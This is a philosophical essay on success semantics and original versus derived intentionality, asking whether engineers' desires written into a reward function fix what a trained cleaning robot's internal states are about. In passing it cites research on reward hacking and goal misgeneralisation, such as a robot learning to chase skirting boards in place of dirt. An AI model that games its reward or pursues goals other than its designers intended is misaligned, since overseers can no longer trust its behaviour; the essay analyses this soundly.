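# Can engineers' intentions, written into a reward function, fix what a machine believes?

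## How can what a machine believes depend on what somebody wants?

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind on which a belief gets its content from the desires it helps to satisfy. The content of a belief is what it represents as being so, and the belief is true if that is so. A hungry man's belief that there is food in the fridge is about food in the fridge because it leads him to go there, and going there would satisfy his hunger if the fridge had food in it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927, and J. T. Whyte turned it into a general theory in two papers, from 1990 and 1991.

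If belief depends on desire in this way, it is unclear how a machine that wants nothing could have beliefs. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. People write it because they want the machine to do something, but the machine itself may want nothing. If so, either it has no beliefs or its beliefs get their content from somebody else's desires, most obviously those of the people who wrote the reward function. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality" (which is not the same as having an intention), and would ask whether the machine's intentionality would then be original or only derived, like a map's.

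### Being about something, and getting it wrong

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes a theory of content as explaining how a thought about a papaya is related to papayas. A naturalistic theory explains this relation without presupposing meaning or aboutness, using only such things as causes, dispositions and learning.

The simplest naturalistic account of what a state is about, that it is about whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. Suppose a woman sees a cat on a dark night and takes it for a dog. If dogs and cats in the dark both regularly put her in this state, then on the causal account the state is about dogs-or-cats-in-the-dark, and she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it matters because a state that could never misrepresent anything would hardly be a belief.

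Success semantics can explain the woman's mistake about the cat, as Shojaeenejad (2017) shows in *Success Semantics*. She wants to give the animal food it will like, and her state combines with that desire to make her put out dog food. Doing so would fulfil her desire if the animal were a dog. That condition is the content of her state, and since the animal is a cat, the state is false. The theory defines the content by what the state leads her to do and the circumstances in which doing it would work, regardless of what caused the state.

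### From Ramsey's chicken to Whyte's theory

Ramsey's own example, in "Facts and Propositions" (dated 1927 and collected in Ramsey 1931, *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*), is a chicken that stops eating a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. One can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that its behaviour is tied to poison because leaving the caterpillars alone is useful if they are poisonous and not otherwise. More generally, if certain actions are useful when p holds and only then, he suggests that one might call those actions a belief that p, and that the belief is true if the actions are useful.

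Ramsey took the thought no further, setting aside beliefs like the chicken's to discuss those that people express in words and consciously assert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, the essay was first inspired by his reading of the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce and of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*, and it ends with a short confession of pragmatism. There Ramsey says that the meaning of a sentence is a matter of the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely of its causes and effects, and that he feels certain of this "but of nothing more definite."

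Whyte (1990) made Ramsey's idea more definite by replacing usefulness with the fulfilment of desires, and dropped the restriction to simple beliefs. When any belief combines with a desire to cause an action, the belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the action fulfils the desire. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) gives the example of a thirsty person who drinks from a flask because they believe there is water in it. Drinking quenches their thirst if the flask does hold water.

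Few actions depend on a single belief, however. Someone who walks to a shop for bread believes that it is a bakery, that it is open, and that she has enough money, and if any of these is false she may go home without bread. Whyte therefore starts with all the beliefs behind an action, whose combined content is given by the condition under which the action would succeed. To isolate the content of one belief, such as that the shop is a bakery, we look at every other combination of beliefs and desires it could be part of (she might also want a recipe, and believe that bakers know recipes) and find what their success conditions have in common. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

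Unforeseen obstacles make more trouble for the claim that true beliefs guarantee success. All the drinker's beliefs may be true and the flask may still have a hole in it. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so one of the drinker's beliefs was false after all. Nanay finds this reply either too weak or empty. If a no-impediment belief is the belief a person needs in order to be moved to act, the reply is too weak, because people often act when they think they merely have a chance. If it is defined as whatever belief must be added for true beliefs to guarantee success, then the guarantee is trivial. Nanay's own version covers only the simple states that directly guide movement, and holds that a correct state of that kind makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. Shojaeenejad extends this weaker link to beliefs in general, while González de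 Prado Salas argues that the range of possible obstacles is open-ended and that this defeats the weaker versions too.

I would not call that dispute settled.

It concerns how tightly truth and success go together, though, and every version of the theory needs something to count as success. Without a desire or goal, an action can neither succeed nor fail, and the theory has no basis for assigning content to a belief.

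### Two definitions and a circle

Whyte's theory has a second half, because desires have contents too. A desire for tea is about tea. Put roughly, and side by side, the two definitions are these:

- A state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would satisfy those desires if P.
- A state is a desire for O if it tends to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.

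Suppose a man wants exactly one desk in his room and believes he has one. When a friend offers him another, he declines. Under the first definition, one of his states is a belief that there is a desk in the room, because declining would give him what he wants if a desk were there. Under the second, his other state is a desire for exactly one desk, because declining would leave him with exactly one if his belief were true.

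Each half sounds right, but together they are circular, because one must already know what the man wants to find out what he believes, and vice versa. The definitions therefore can't help a reader who knows neither.

Philosophers have a standard technique for terms that are defined by one another. They replace the terms with variables and say that there are things which stand in the relations described. Shojaeenejad tries it here and finds that too little remains. We are left with two sorts of state that combine to cause behaviour, where the second sort acquires a property F when the first sort has a property T. Nothing in this makes T truth and F fulfilment, so one could equally call the first sort desires and the second beliefs. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel have defended the circle as harmless so long as there is independent evidence for one side of it, for instance about what the man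 wants. Shojaeenejad replies, with good reason, that this would turn success semantics into advice on how to attribute beliefs, when it was meant to explain what it is to have a belief.

### Basic desires

In the 1991 paper, Whyte proposed starting with a few desires whose content does not depend on any belief, which he called basic desires. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, quotes the plan. The first definition gives the contents of the beliefs that work with the basic desires, the second gives the contents of further desires that work with those beliefs, and so on.

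Whyte started from Russell's observation that a desire goes away when people get what they want. Wittgenstein objected that this is not enough to identify what a desire is for, since sour milk can end a desire for food without being what was desired. Whyte therefore added reinforcement, the strengthening of a behaviour by its results. A person who wants chocolate and gets some from the fridge will be readier to go to the fridge the next time she wants chocolate, but a person who loses her appetite over sour milk will not be readier to drink sour milk. On this account, a basic desire is for O if O would make the desire go away and would also strengthen the tendency to do whatever led to O when the desire is next active. The strengthening need never take place, so a creature can have a basic desire before it has ever satisfied one.

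This definition doesn't mention belief, so it would break the circle if it worked. Whyte saw that it fails in two kinds of case. In the first, a woman who wants real cherries buys imitation ones that taste exactly the same. Her desire goes away and her habit of buying from that stall grows stronger, although she didn't get what she wanted. In the second, a friend slips cherries into her handbag without her noticing, so she has what she wanted but no habit is strengthened.

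Whyte's remedy was to say that the content of a basic desire is what would satisfy it in this reinforcing way under normal conditions. He settled on defining normal conditions as those that would go on reinforcing however much the agent's perception improved. With a sharper palate, the woman would notice the imitation cherries and stop buying them. "Normal" cannot mean "conditions in which the desire goes away exactly when it is fulfilled", because the definition is meant to explain fulfilment. It also cannot mean "usual", because people can usually be wrong.

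Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we have to know what somebody wants before we can say what would count as an improvement in her perception. Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious, because an improvement could simply be a greater ability to tell things apart, but ends up agreeing with the objection. Most such increases are irrelevant to a given desire. We have to know that a woman wants cherries to see why telling real cherries from imitations matters to her desire and telling microscopic events apart doesn't. Sharper senses might also change the desire itself, so that a woman who used to like any cherry came to want only one variety. They also don't help when someone force-feeds her cherries, because she then takes no action that could be strengthened.

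Shojaeenejad proposes starting from simpler desires. The desire for real cherries isn't basic, because whether it goes away depends on whether the woman believes she has eaten real cherries. But if she craves a cherry-like taste, the taste itself quiets the craving and strengthens whatever led her to the taste, regardless of what she believes about fruit. Imitation cherries give her that taste, so they fulfil the craving and there is no error to explain. Shojaeenejad calls such states immediate desires. "Sensory inclinations" is a more descriptive name, since their objects are the agent's own sensations, such as the end of an itch or the feeling of drinking. Infants and many animals presumably have them without any beliefs about their own experience. The definition no longer needs to mention normal conditions.

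The theory then builds in levels. The first beliefs, or something more like perceptions, get their content from the conditions in which acting on them would lead to the sensations in question. These beliefs give content to new desires, which give content to new beliefs. A creature at the lowest level can be wrong about whether a red, round thing will taste of cherry. But it cannot yet care whether the cherry is genuine, and it cannot represent that difference until it reaches a higher level.

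The levels also help with an objection Chandler raised to Whyte's way of building outwards. Whyte defined a belief's content by the success of actions based on it, whatever desire they serve. Suppose reinforcement has given us the content of one desire, for chocolate, and we turn to the belief that there is chocolate in the fridge. If that belief combines with no other desire to guide action, the construction stops there. If it does combine with others, such as a desire to hide the chocolate from the children, we need their contents before we can apply the definition, and those are what we were trying to find. Chandler's objection holds against Whyte's definition as worded. A theory in levels can avoid this problem by using, at each stage, only the desires it has already explained, but it then needs an argument that a belief keeps the same content when later desires are added.

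### A robot that cleans floors

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a repeated exchange between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which for practical purposes means the information it has about its situation. It takes an action. The environment then passes to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The mapping from states to actions is the agent's policy, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so as to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The quantity to increase is

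R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward in the series counts for about 39 per cent of its face value.

Many algorithms also keep an estimate of each state's value, which is the amount of reward likely to follow from it. After every step, they move the estimate for the earlier state a little towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the later state. States that yield no reward themselves can therefore acquire a high value if they lead to states that do.

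Suppose engineers who want clean floors build a robot. Its state consists of what its camera shows, its position and its battery charge, and its actions are wheel movements. The engineers' code gives a reward of +1 for every gram that passes a sensor in the suction pipe and −0.1 for every metre driven. Ignoring discounting, a 30-metre trip that brings in 8 grams gets a reward of 8 − 3 = 5, and the same trip for 2 grams gets −1. Over many thousands of trips, the algorithm adjusts the network that controls the wheels, and the robot learns to cross bare corridors, despite the small negative reward, to reach rooms where the sensor will register a lot. The *written reward* is what the code actually rewards, and it is defined by grams and metres rather than by how clean the floors are.

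After training, the network has an internal state, X, that no engineer put there. X becomes active when the camera shows certain patches of floor, and the robot then drives to them. X might be a belief that there is dirt there. Success semantics would check this by finding the condition under which the driving that X causes would satisfy the desire behind it. This check works only if there is a desire behind the driving.

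The reward looks like a promising candidate for what the machine wants. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed, as a law of animal learning, that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely when the same situation recurs. Reinforcement learning comes partly from that idea, and Whyte's account of basic desires relies on a closely related one. Engineers also commonly describe maximising reward as the agent's goal.

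Still, a reward is not yet a desire in Whyte's sense. A basic desire is a state inside the agent that drives its behaviour and goes away when the agent gets what it desires. The reward is a number that arrives after the action and affects later behaviour by changing the policy. By convention, engineers treat the part of the system that computes the reward as belonging to the environment, because that part defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. If the engineers switch off learning before they sell the robot, it goes on cleaning without receiving any reward. The policy need not contain a desire either. It can be as simple as a table that lists an action for each state, without the separate representations of how things are and how they should be that the two definitions presuppose.

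Moving the foundations to sensory inclinations does not close this gap. A floor robot presumably has no tastes or itches. The definition of a sensory inclination does not mention biology, so somebody could build a robot to fit it, with a low-battery state that drives the robot to the charger, ends when it charges, and strengthens whatever route it took. But reinforcement learning does not require such a state, and the cleaning robot may work without one.

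The missing desire might come from a goal that training produced inside the network or, in a machine that takes instructions, from a user's prompt. The question here is about the engineers, who certainly want something and wrote the reward to get it.

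## What is the difference between original and derived intentionality?

A road map is about certain roads because people drew it to show those roads and read it that way. A driver's belief that the next exit is closed seems to be about the exit without anyone having to read it. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. They say the belief's intentionality is original because it does not come from the aboutness of anything else, while the map's is derived from people's thoughts and purposes. If the engineers' desires determined what the cleaning robot's state X is about, X would seem more like the map than the driver's belief.

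### Smoke signals and Chinese symbols

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, compares a computer to a chess set that plays by itself. The computer moves tokens according to rules that depend only on which token is where. If people find a good interpretation of the tokens, the computer's outputs make sense under it, even though the computer didn't need to use the tokens' meanings to produce them.

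Haugeland then asks what such a machine might lack, however intelligently it behaved. One candidate is what he calls original intentionality. Perhaps the machine's tokens have meaning only because people give them meaning, as they do with smoke signals and writing.

He was not convinced by this himself. Unless original intentionality is a kind of magic, he thought, it must depend on how a thing is built and what it is disposed to do in its environment, and it is hard to see what a robot that always acted intelligently would lack. Nobody thinks that a book holds the opinions printed in it, partly because the book does nothing about them. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them when it met contrary evidence, which suggests that they would be its own. Haugeland lists "caring" as a separate candidate, on the idea that nothing can mean what it says unless it has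 a stake in the matter. On success semantics, caring and original intentionality are closely related, since a belief has content only if somebody wants something.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was far more confident that computers lack understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones people hand in, and he can follow them by matching shapes alone. With good enough rules, his answers would pass for a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

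His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Beliefs and other intentional states have content. What makes a state the belief that it is raining is what it represents, whatever its form.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to give a machine intentional states.

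Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third premise. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

Searle also concluded that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. This stronger claim does not follow from the four steps. Even if a program is not enough for content, a robot also has a camera, wheels and a history, and one of these might supply what the program doesn't.

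Searle imagined himself inside a robot, still shuffling Chinese symbols, some of which now come from a television camera while others drive the motors. He knows nothing about the camera or the motors, and he concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all. But his ignorance is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to success semantics, what a state is about depends on the actions it causes and on when those actions would succeed. A component that passes signals along need not know either of these things, just as a single nerve cell need not know what a person is looking at.

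### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle treated the capacity of speech to represent things as part of the mind's more general capacity to relate an organism to the world. Klawitter accordingly writes in *Intentionality of perception* that speech acts, on Searle's view, have a derived form of intentionality. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared a man's remarks that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

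The man's thirst has intrinsic intentionality, Searle's name for the original kind. The French sentence really has a meaning, but it derives that meaning from French speakers, and the same string of letters might have meant something else or nothing. The lawn has no intentionality. It is only in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, which Searle calls "as-if" intentionality. By "intrinsic" he means that a state really has intentionality and does not get it from somebody else's uses of it or attitudes towards it. The term does not imply that the state has its content regardless of its surroundings.

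Searle puts thermostats in the same class as the lawn. He thinks people are speaking figuratively when they say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, and that the thermostat does not have even derived intentionality. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that engineers' desires could give a robot beliefs. If the cleaning robot is like the thermostat, then X has no content, so the engineers cannot have supplied any.

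Other philosophers have been more willing to credit simple devices with some intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) describes a drinks machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts an American quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. The laws of physics explain Q equally well in both cases, so the machine could just as well be a detector of quarters-or-discs. (This is the disjunction problem again, with coins in place of cats and dogs.) Only the intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make it a quarter-detector, and so make its response to a disc an error. Dennett and Haugeland present this as a textbook case of derived intentionality, though Dennett later rejected the distinction between derived and original intentionality.

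People may disagree partly because they have different features of a device in mind. A thermostat's dial has derived content, as a sentence does, because people read the temperature off it. It is much less clear whether the switch behind the dial represents anything, since nobody reads it, and X is more like the switch.

### Three things "derived" can mean

Searle defines derived intentionality as the result of other people's uses or attitudes. His definition leaves open how the intentionality results from them, and at least three different relations would fit it.

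Words and maps have their content because of present use or convention. If French speakers all began to use "soif" for hunger, the word would come to mean hunger, even though its spelling stayed the same.

A device's content may come from its maker's purpose. Suppose that a manufacturer builds a thermostat to turn on the heating when the room falls below 18 degrees, but it does so at 21. That is a mistake because of what the manufacturer meant it to do, even if nobody uses the thermostat. Purpose and use can also conflict. Dennett and Haugeland imagine someone shipping the drinks machine to Panama after ten years in the United States. There it accepts quarter-balboas, which it cannot tell from American quarters because American mints struck them from the same stock, and the American quarter now counts as the dud. When the machine accepts a quarter-balboa on its first day in Panama, the maker's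 purpose suggests that it has mistaken the coin for a quarter, while the new owner's use suggests that it has detected the coin correctly. Dennett and Haugeland see little reason to care which answer we choose.

The third relation is merely causal. A girl believes that the red berries in the hedge are poisonous because her parents taught her so. Her belief comes from their thoughts about the berries in the sense that she would not have had it without them.

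Yet her belief is not derived in the way the map's content is. Suppose the berries are harmless and her parents only wanted to keep her away from the neighbour's hedge. If they had said and done exactly the same things, she would still believe that the berries are poisonous. Their thoughts explain how she came to have the belief, but they do not make it a belief about poison. Similarly, a baker's intentions help bring a loaf into existence, but its ingredients and baking make it bread. A banknote, by contrast, is money because of how people regard it, and a forger's perfect copy is not money.

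If causal origin were enough to make a belief's intentionality derived, almost every belief learned from another person would be derived, and the contrast between people and maps would collapse. Searle's position also conflicts with this idea. He says that if engineers built a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, it would obviously be able to think, and that whether other materials would do is an empirical question. Such a machine would owe its existence to its makers' purposes as much as any thermostat does, yet its thoughts would have original intentionality. The dispute about machines must therefore be about what determines a state's content, not who helped cause the state.

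Even this stronger kind of dependence may be less damaging than it sounds. Tyler Burge, another defender of original intentionality, imagined a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because doctors use the word only for an ailment of the joints. If they had used it more widely, the same man, with the same history and the same words in his head, would have had a different belief, and it might have been true. What he believes depends in part on what other people mean by a word, yet few would deny that he has beliefs of his own about his leg. So the claim that a derived belief is not really a belief needs further argument.

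### Changing only what the maker meant

One can test whether the contents of a machine's states depend on its maker's intentions by imagining that she meant it to do something else, while the machine, its history and its surroundings stay the same. This takes some contriving, because a maker with other purposes has to have built exactly the same machine in exactly the same way. If the contents would change, they depend on the maker's intentions. If they wouldn't, her intentions are irrelevant, but users might still be supplying the content, so one would have to vary their intentions as well.

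A map's content is derived from what people intend by it or how they understand it. A woman sketches a map of some paths and a lake for a friend. If she had drawn the same lines with another valley in mind, they would have been a map of that valley, and a missing path would have been a mistake about that valley instead. What a printed map shows depends less on what one cartographer was thinking, because readers go by its title and legend. But if people came to understand the title and legend differently, the map would show something different.

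An engineer has a new calculator with a key marked D. She enters 7 D 2, and the display shows 3. The answer is wrong if she meant D to divide, since it should be 3.5, but right if she meant D to give the number of whole times 2 goes into 7. The circuit is the same either way. If the circuit's behavior alone determined what D was for, then a circuit that always dropped the remainder would be a circuit for whole-number division regardless of what she meant, and no calculator could ever be wrong because of a fault in its design.

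The programmer of a hand-coded chess program decides that a certain place in the computer's memory will hold the position of the white king. Dennett and Haugeland accept that states like this are about the board, but only derivatively. A simpler game shows how the same program might have been about something else. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg in between. Haugeland describes a game with 33 dominoes and two baskets, in which the player moves certain groups of three dominoes, each domino to the opposite basket, and shows that it is structurally the same game. One program could therefore serve for both. The same state would mean that there is a peg in hole D2 if the program's author had solitaire in mind, or that domino D2 is in the starting basket if she had dominoes in mind.

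In a letter to Dennett, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) argued that such examples are rare and arise only when a problem has some symmetry, and that philosophers gave them too much weight. He thought a reasonably elaborate robot would have only one possible interpretation, just as a long message in a simple code has only one solution.

People are not free to interpret a machine however they like, although Searle sometimes suggests they are. Haugeland supports this point with some strings of arithmetical symbols that look like gibberish, which he treats as if they were in code. There are more than a trillion ways to shuffle the usual meanings of the fifteen symbols. Most of these produce more gibberish, but one turns every string into a true equation. This does not make the machine's content original, though, because a coded message with only one solution still gets its meaning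 from the person who wrote it.

**The cleaning robot.** In the other three cases somebody gave the lines, the key or the memory cell its job, but nobody did this for X, which came out of training. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which has learned to score loan applicants from millions of old cases. With other training data, the same initial program could have ended up assessing people's politics. A rejected applicant points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what this number means. The bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself. If the number had come from the chess program, she could have asked the programmer what it meant.

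Suppose one team of engineers wants clean floors, while another is studying allergies and wants samples of household dust but does not care about the floors. By coincidence, both write the reward function from the earlier example, based on grams collected and metres driven. They train their robots in identical rooms, and every random choice in the training comes out the same way, so the two networks are identical, each with its own X. Then someone spills a bag of sugar in front of each robot. X becomes active in both, and both robots drive over and suck up the sugar.

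The first team counts this as a success, but the second counts it as a failure because the robot has found no dust and has spoiled the sample. If the engineers' desires fix the content of X, X is true in one robot and false in the other, even though the robots and their histories are exactly alike.

One reason to say this is that the robots exist only because the two teams wanted something, and what they wanted differs in just the way that matters to whether the trip succeeded. But the teams' wishes could affect training only through the reward, which was the same for both. Neither team meant anything by X, since neither knew it was there, whereas the woman meant each line on her sketch map to stand for a path. We can apply the test quickly to the map because we already agree on what makes a map a map of somewhere, but we have no such agreement about a state like X.

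### What hangs on it

For Searle, the issue is whether machines can think. He holds that whether a system has a mind must be a fact about the system itself, because otherwise anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them. If a computer's intentionality exists only in the minds of its programmers and users, then the computer doesn't think, however well it performs. Paul Churchland, who reviewed Searle's 1992 book in the London Review of Books, points out that explaining what a computer does by what it believes would then never be more than a metaphor, and the literal explanation would have to come from sciences such as physics. "The robot went to the corner because it thought there was dirt there" would be a metaphor, like "the lawn drooped because it was thirsty".

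Among Searle's opponents, McCarthy was prepared to say that even thermostats have beliefs. Searle thought this was enough to refute any theory that implied it. Haugeland, another opponent, argued more cautiously that if a robot defended its opinions and changed them when it met contrary evidence, anyone who still called their intentionality derived would have to say what the robot lacked.

Whether a machine's intentionality is original or derived also determines whose standard it violates when it makes a mistake. When the drinks machine accepts a worthless disc, it goes wrong by the standard of people who want quarters. If they decided to collect discs instead, it would be working well. The woman who put out dog food for a cat was wrong by her own standard, because she wanted the animal to like its food. If the content of X comes from the engineers, the robots are like the drinks machine,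 and one of them made a mistake over the sugar only because the allergy researchers built it. If the content is original, either both robots were mistaken or neither was, and the engineers could not tell which by consulting their own wishes.

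## How would engineers' desires fix the content of a machine's beliefs?

Whyte defined a belief by what it does in combination with the believer's own desires, and other definitions also mention desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that a person believes something if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were true. The cleaning robot may have no desires to use in such a definition, so the obvious solution is to use the engineers' desires instead.

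The engineers' desires can't play the whole role that a person's own desires play. When a thirsty woman reaches for a flask, her desire for water helps to move her arm and also sets the standard by which the reaching succeeds or fails. The engineers' desire for clean floors only sets the standard. The trained network moves the robot, and the engineers may be asleep when it sets off down the corridor. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that work with people. When someone acts on her own intention, we needn't specify whose intention it is, but with a machine we must, because one party may have the intention while another carries it out.

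With the two jobs separated, the definition becomes:

> State X of machine M has content P if X is disposed to cause M to behave in ways that would satisfy the engineers' desire D if P were true.

On the designer account, the robot's state X has the content that there is dirt ahead if X is disposed to cause driving that would give the engineers what they want if there were dirt ahead.

The account needs two refinements to be at its strongest. The engineers want many things, including lunch, and their neighbours want things too. Unless something connects D to the robot, anybody's desire could give its states content. D should therefore be the desire that led the engineers to write the reward that trained X to cause this driving. The other refinement concerns P. If 5 grams of dust would make the trip a success, then so would 5 grams of dust on a Tuesday, but X is not about Tuesdays. P should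 be the least demanding condition that is enough for success, assuming that the wheels turn, the corridor is clear and so on. (That assumption brings back the dispute about unforeseen obstacles, which the designer account inherits from Whyte.)

### From desire to content

The account depends on a chain with five links:

desire → reward code → training → policy → internal state → content

*RDA* (2026), a paper on automating the design of rewards, states much of this chain formally. A designer gives an instruction I, perhaps in words or as a video of the behaviour she wants. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy, L(E, R). A score, S(L(E, R), I), measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction, and the problem is to find the R that maximises this score. Because the formula scores only behaviour, it covers the chain only as far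 as the policy, and the designer account adds the last two links.

**From desire to reward code.** Some desires can't be turned into a reward of the usual kind. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like before a reward can express them, both for an agent with its own goals and for a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue hers. Four of their conditions are standard in decision theory:

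- The designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Her rankings do not run in a circle.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

The fifth condition is that adding the same step to the beginning of two courses of events must multiply the difference in their worth by a factor γ that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a reward based on the latest observation and action, together with such a discount factor, can represent them.

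Ordinary desires can violate the fifth condition. Suppose the engineers want the robot to visit the kitchen and the hall once each, and see no benefit in a second visit to either. If the robot's observations show only the room it is in, a second kitchen visit earns the same reward as the first. The engineers could set γ to 0 after a kitchen visit to cancel the reward for a second one, but this would also cancel the reward for going on to the hall. Giving the robot a record of the rooms it has visited solves the problem, but without one, no reward code of this kind expresses what the engineers want.

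Even if some reward could express the desire, the engineers may not find it. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people can rarely write by hand a reward that fully captures their objectives. A designer instead writes a simpler one, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove unwanted incentives. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists redundancy, reward hacking and a mismatch with people's preferences as recurring faults. A redundant reward for the robot might reward each gram once in the pipe and again in the dustbin. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly, as if it were an end, can produce a policy that stays at the means permanently. If the engineers discover what they want partly by watching the robot, there may also have been no definite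 desire D for the first version of the code to express.

**From reward code to training.** A reward can affect the robot only through the trips it makes. If the robot never enters a bedroom during training, the reward the code would have given there makes no difference. A jammed sensor would also break this link, since the robot would then learn from numbers unrelated to the floor.

A policy can earn a high reward in training without being the one the engineers hoped for. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes research on goal misgeneralisation, in which deployed agents may pursue goals that conflict with those encoded in the training objective. If the dust in the training rooms always lay along the skirting boards, the robot could learn to drive to skirting boards and keep doing so in a house where the dust collects under the table. On the designer account, X would still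 have the content that there is dirt ahead, and in that house it would nearly always be false. It seems at least as natural to think that X is about skirting boards and nearly always true.

Two networks could follow the same policy but differ internally. One might contain a single state that becomes active at dusty patches and causes the driving. In the other, thousands of units might each contribute a little, so there would be no single state that the definition could apply to.

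The earlier links are all causal, so experiments could in principle check them. The last link, from internal state to content, is a philosophical claim. Someone like Searle, who denies that a thermostat has even derived intentionality, could accept the whole causal history and still hold that X has no content. The designer account assumes that a state represents the condition under which the behaviour it causes would succeed, and that this holds even when the standard of success is someone else's. Success semantics supports the first assumption, but the second is new.

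### Grams, clean floors and sales

The definition refers to "the engineers' desire", but the engineers want things at several removes. Researchers who study faulty rewards already make one of the distinctions we need. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward function expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent does not know this function and optimises a proxy for it instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly contrasts what developers actually want with a proxy that they build from people's annotations, labels from other AI systems, or automatic checks. The designer account could take its standard of success from either one, or from something beyond both. This gives three versions:

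- On the *written-reward version*, behaviour succeeds if it earns what the code in fact pays for. The code takes the place of a desire here, since the engineers may not care about the sensor in the pipe for its own sake.
- On the *intended-reward version*, behaviour succeeds if it achieves what the engineers meant the code to pay for, which is to get dirt off the floor without too much driving.
- On the *further-goal version*, behaviour succeeds if it brings about whatever the engineers wanted that reward for. Suppose they work for a company and want it to sell more robots.

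Suppose X becomes active and sends the robot to a patch 10 metres away, which holds 5 grams of dust. The code gives +1 per gram and −0.1 per metre, so the total reward for the trip is 5 − 1 = 4.

To find the content of X, we need the condition under which such a trip would succeed. Rewards come in amounts, but a desire is usually either satisfied or not, so we have to decide how much reward counts as success. If only the best available trip counted, X would have to mean something like "nowhere is better than this", which is an odd thing to believe about a patch of floor. For example, if another patch 4 metres away also held 5 grams, going there would earn a reward of 4.6. The trip to the first patch would then fail, and X would be false, even though the dust was there.

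A fixed pass mark, such as 3 points, has a different fault. It would make the content of X depend on an arbitrary choice of units. As Bowling and colleagues show, preferences determine a reward only up to a positive scale factor, so the engineers could have expressed the same preferences by giving 2 points for each gram and −0.2 for each metre. With a pass mark of 3, the original code requires at least 4 grams and the doubled code only 2.5. It is better to count the trip as a success if it scores more than staying put, which scores 0, because doubling the numbers doesn't change which trips meet that test.

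If *g* is the number of grams that will pass the sensor, the reward for a 10-metre trip is *g* − 1, which is positive when *g* is more than 1. So on the written-reward version, X's content is that the patch will yield more than 1 gram at the sensor. With 5 grams at the sensor, X is true.

For the intended-reward version, suppose the engineers chose the numbers in the code because they think removing a gram of dirt is worth 10 metres of driving. If the trip removes *m* grams of dirt, it is worth *m* − 1 to them, and it succeeds if *m* is more than 1. In this room, all the dirt the robot picks up passes the sensor, and nothing else does. So *m* and *g* are both 5, the trip is worth 4 on either version, and the two versions would still agree if we changed the amount of dust. But they give X different contents, because one is about what will happen in a pipe and the other is about dirt on a floor.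 We couldn't work out which is right from any behaviour in this room, so we would have to look at cases where the written reward differs from what the engineers meant.

The figure of 1 gram holds only for this distance. At 30 metres, the robot needs more than 3 grams for a net gain. If X causes the driving at both distances, while another state tracks how far away the patch is, then the most exact content X can have on its own is that the patch holds enough dirt for the drive to yield a net gain. "There is dirt there" is therefore a reasonable but rough translation of X.

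The further-goal version gives X the wrong content. On this version, the trip succeeds if it helps to sell a robot, so X has the content that driving to the patch will help to sell a robot. The table compares the three versions for a 10-metre trip.

| What happens | Written reward | Intended reward | Further goal (sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch holds 5 grams of dust, and nobody is at home | 4, so X is true | 4, so X is true | No sale, so X is false |
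| The patch holds 0.6 grams of dust, and nobody is at home | −0.4, so X is false | −0.4, so X is false | No sale, so X is false |
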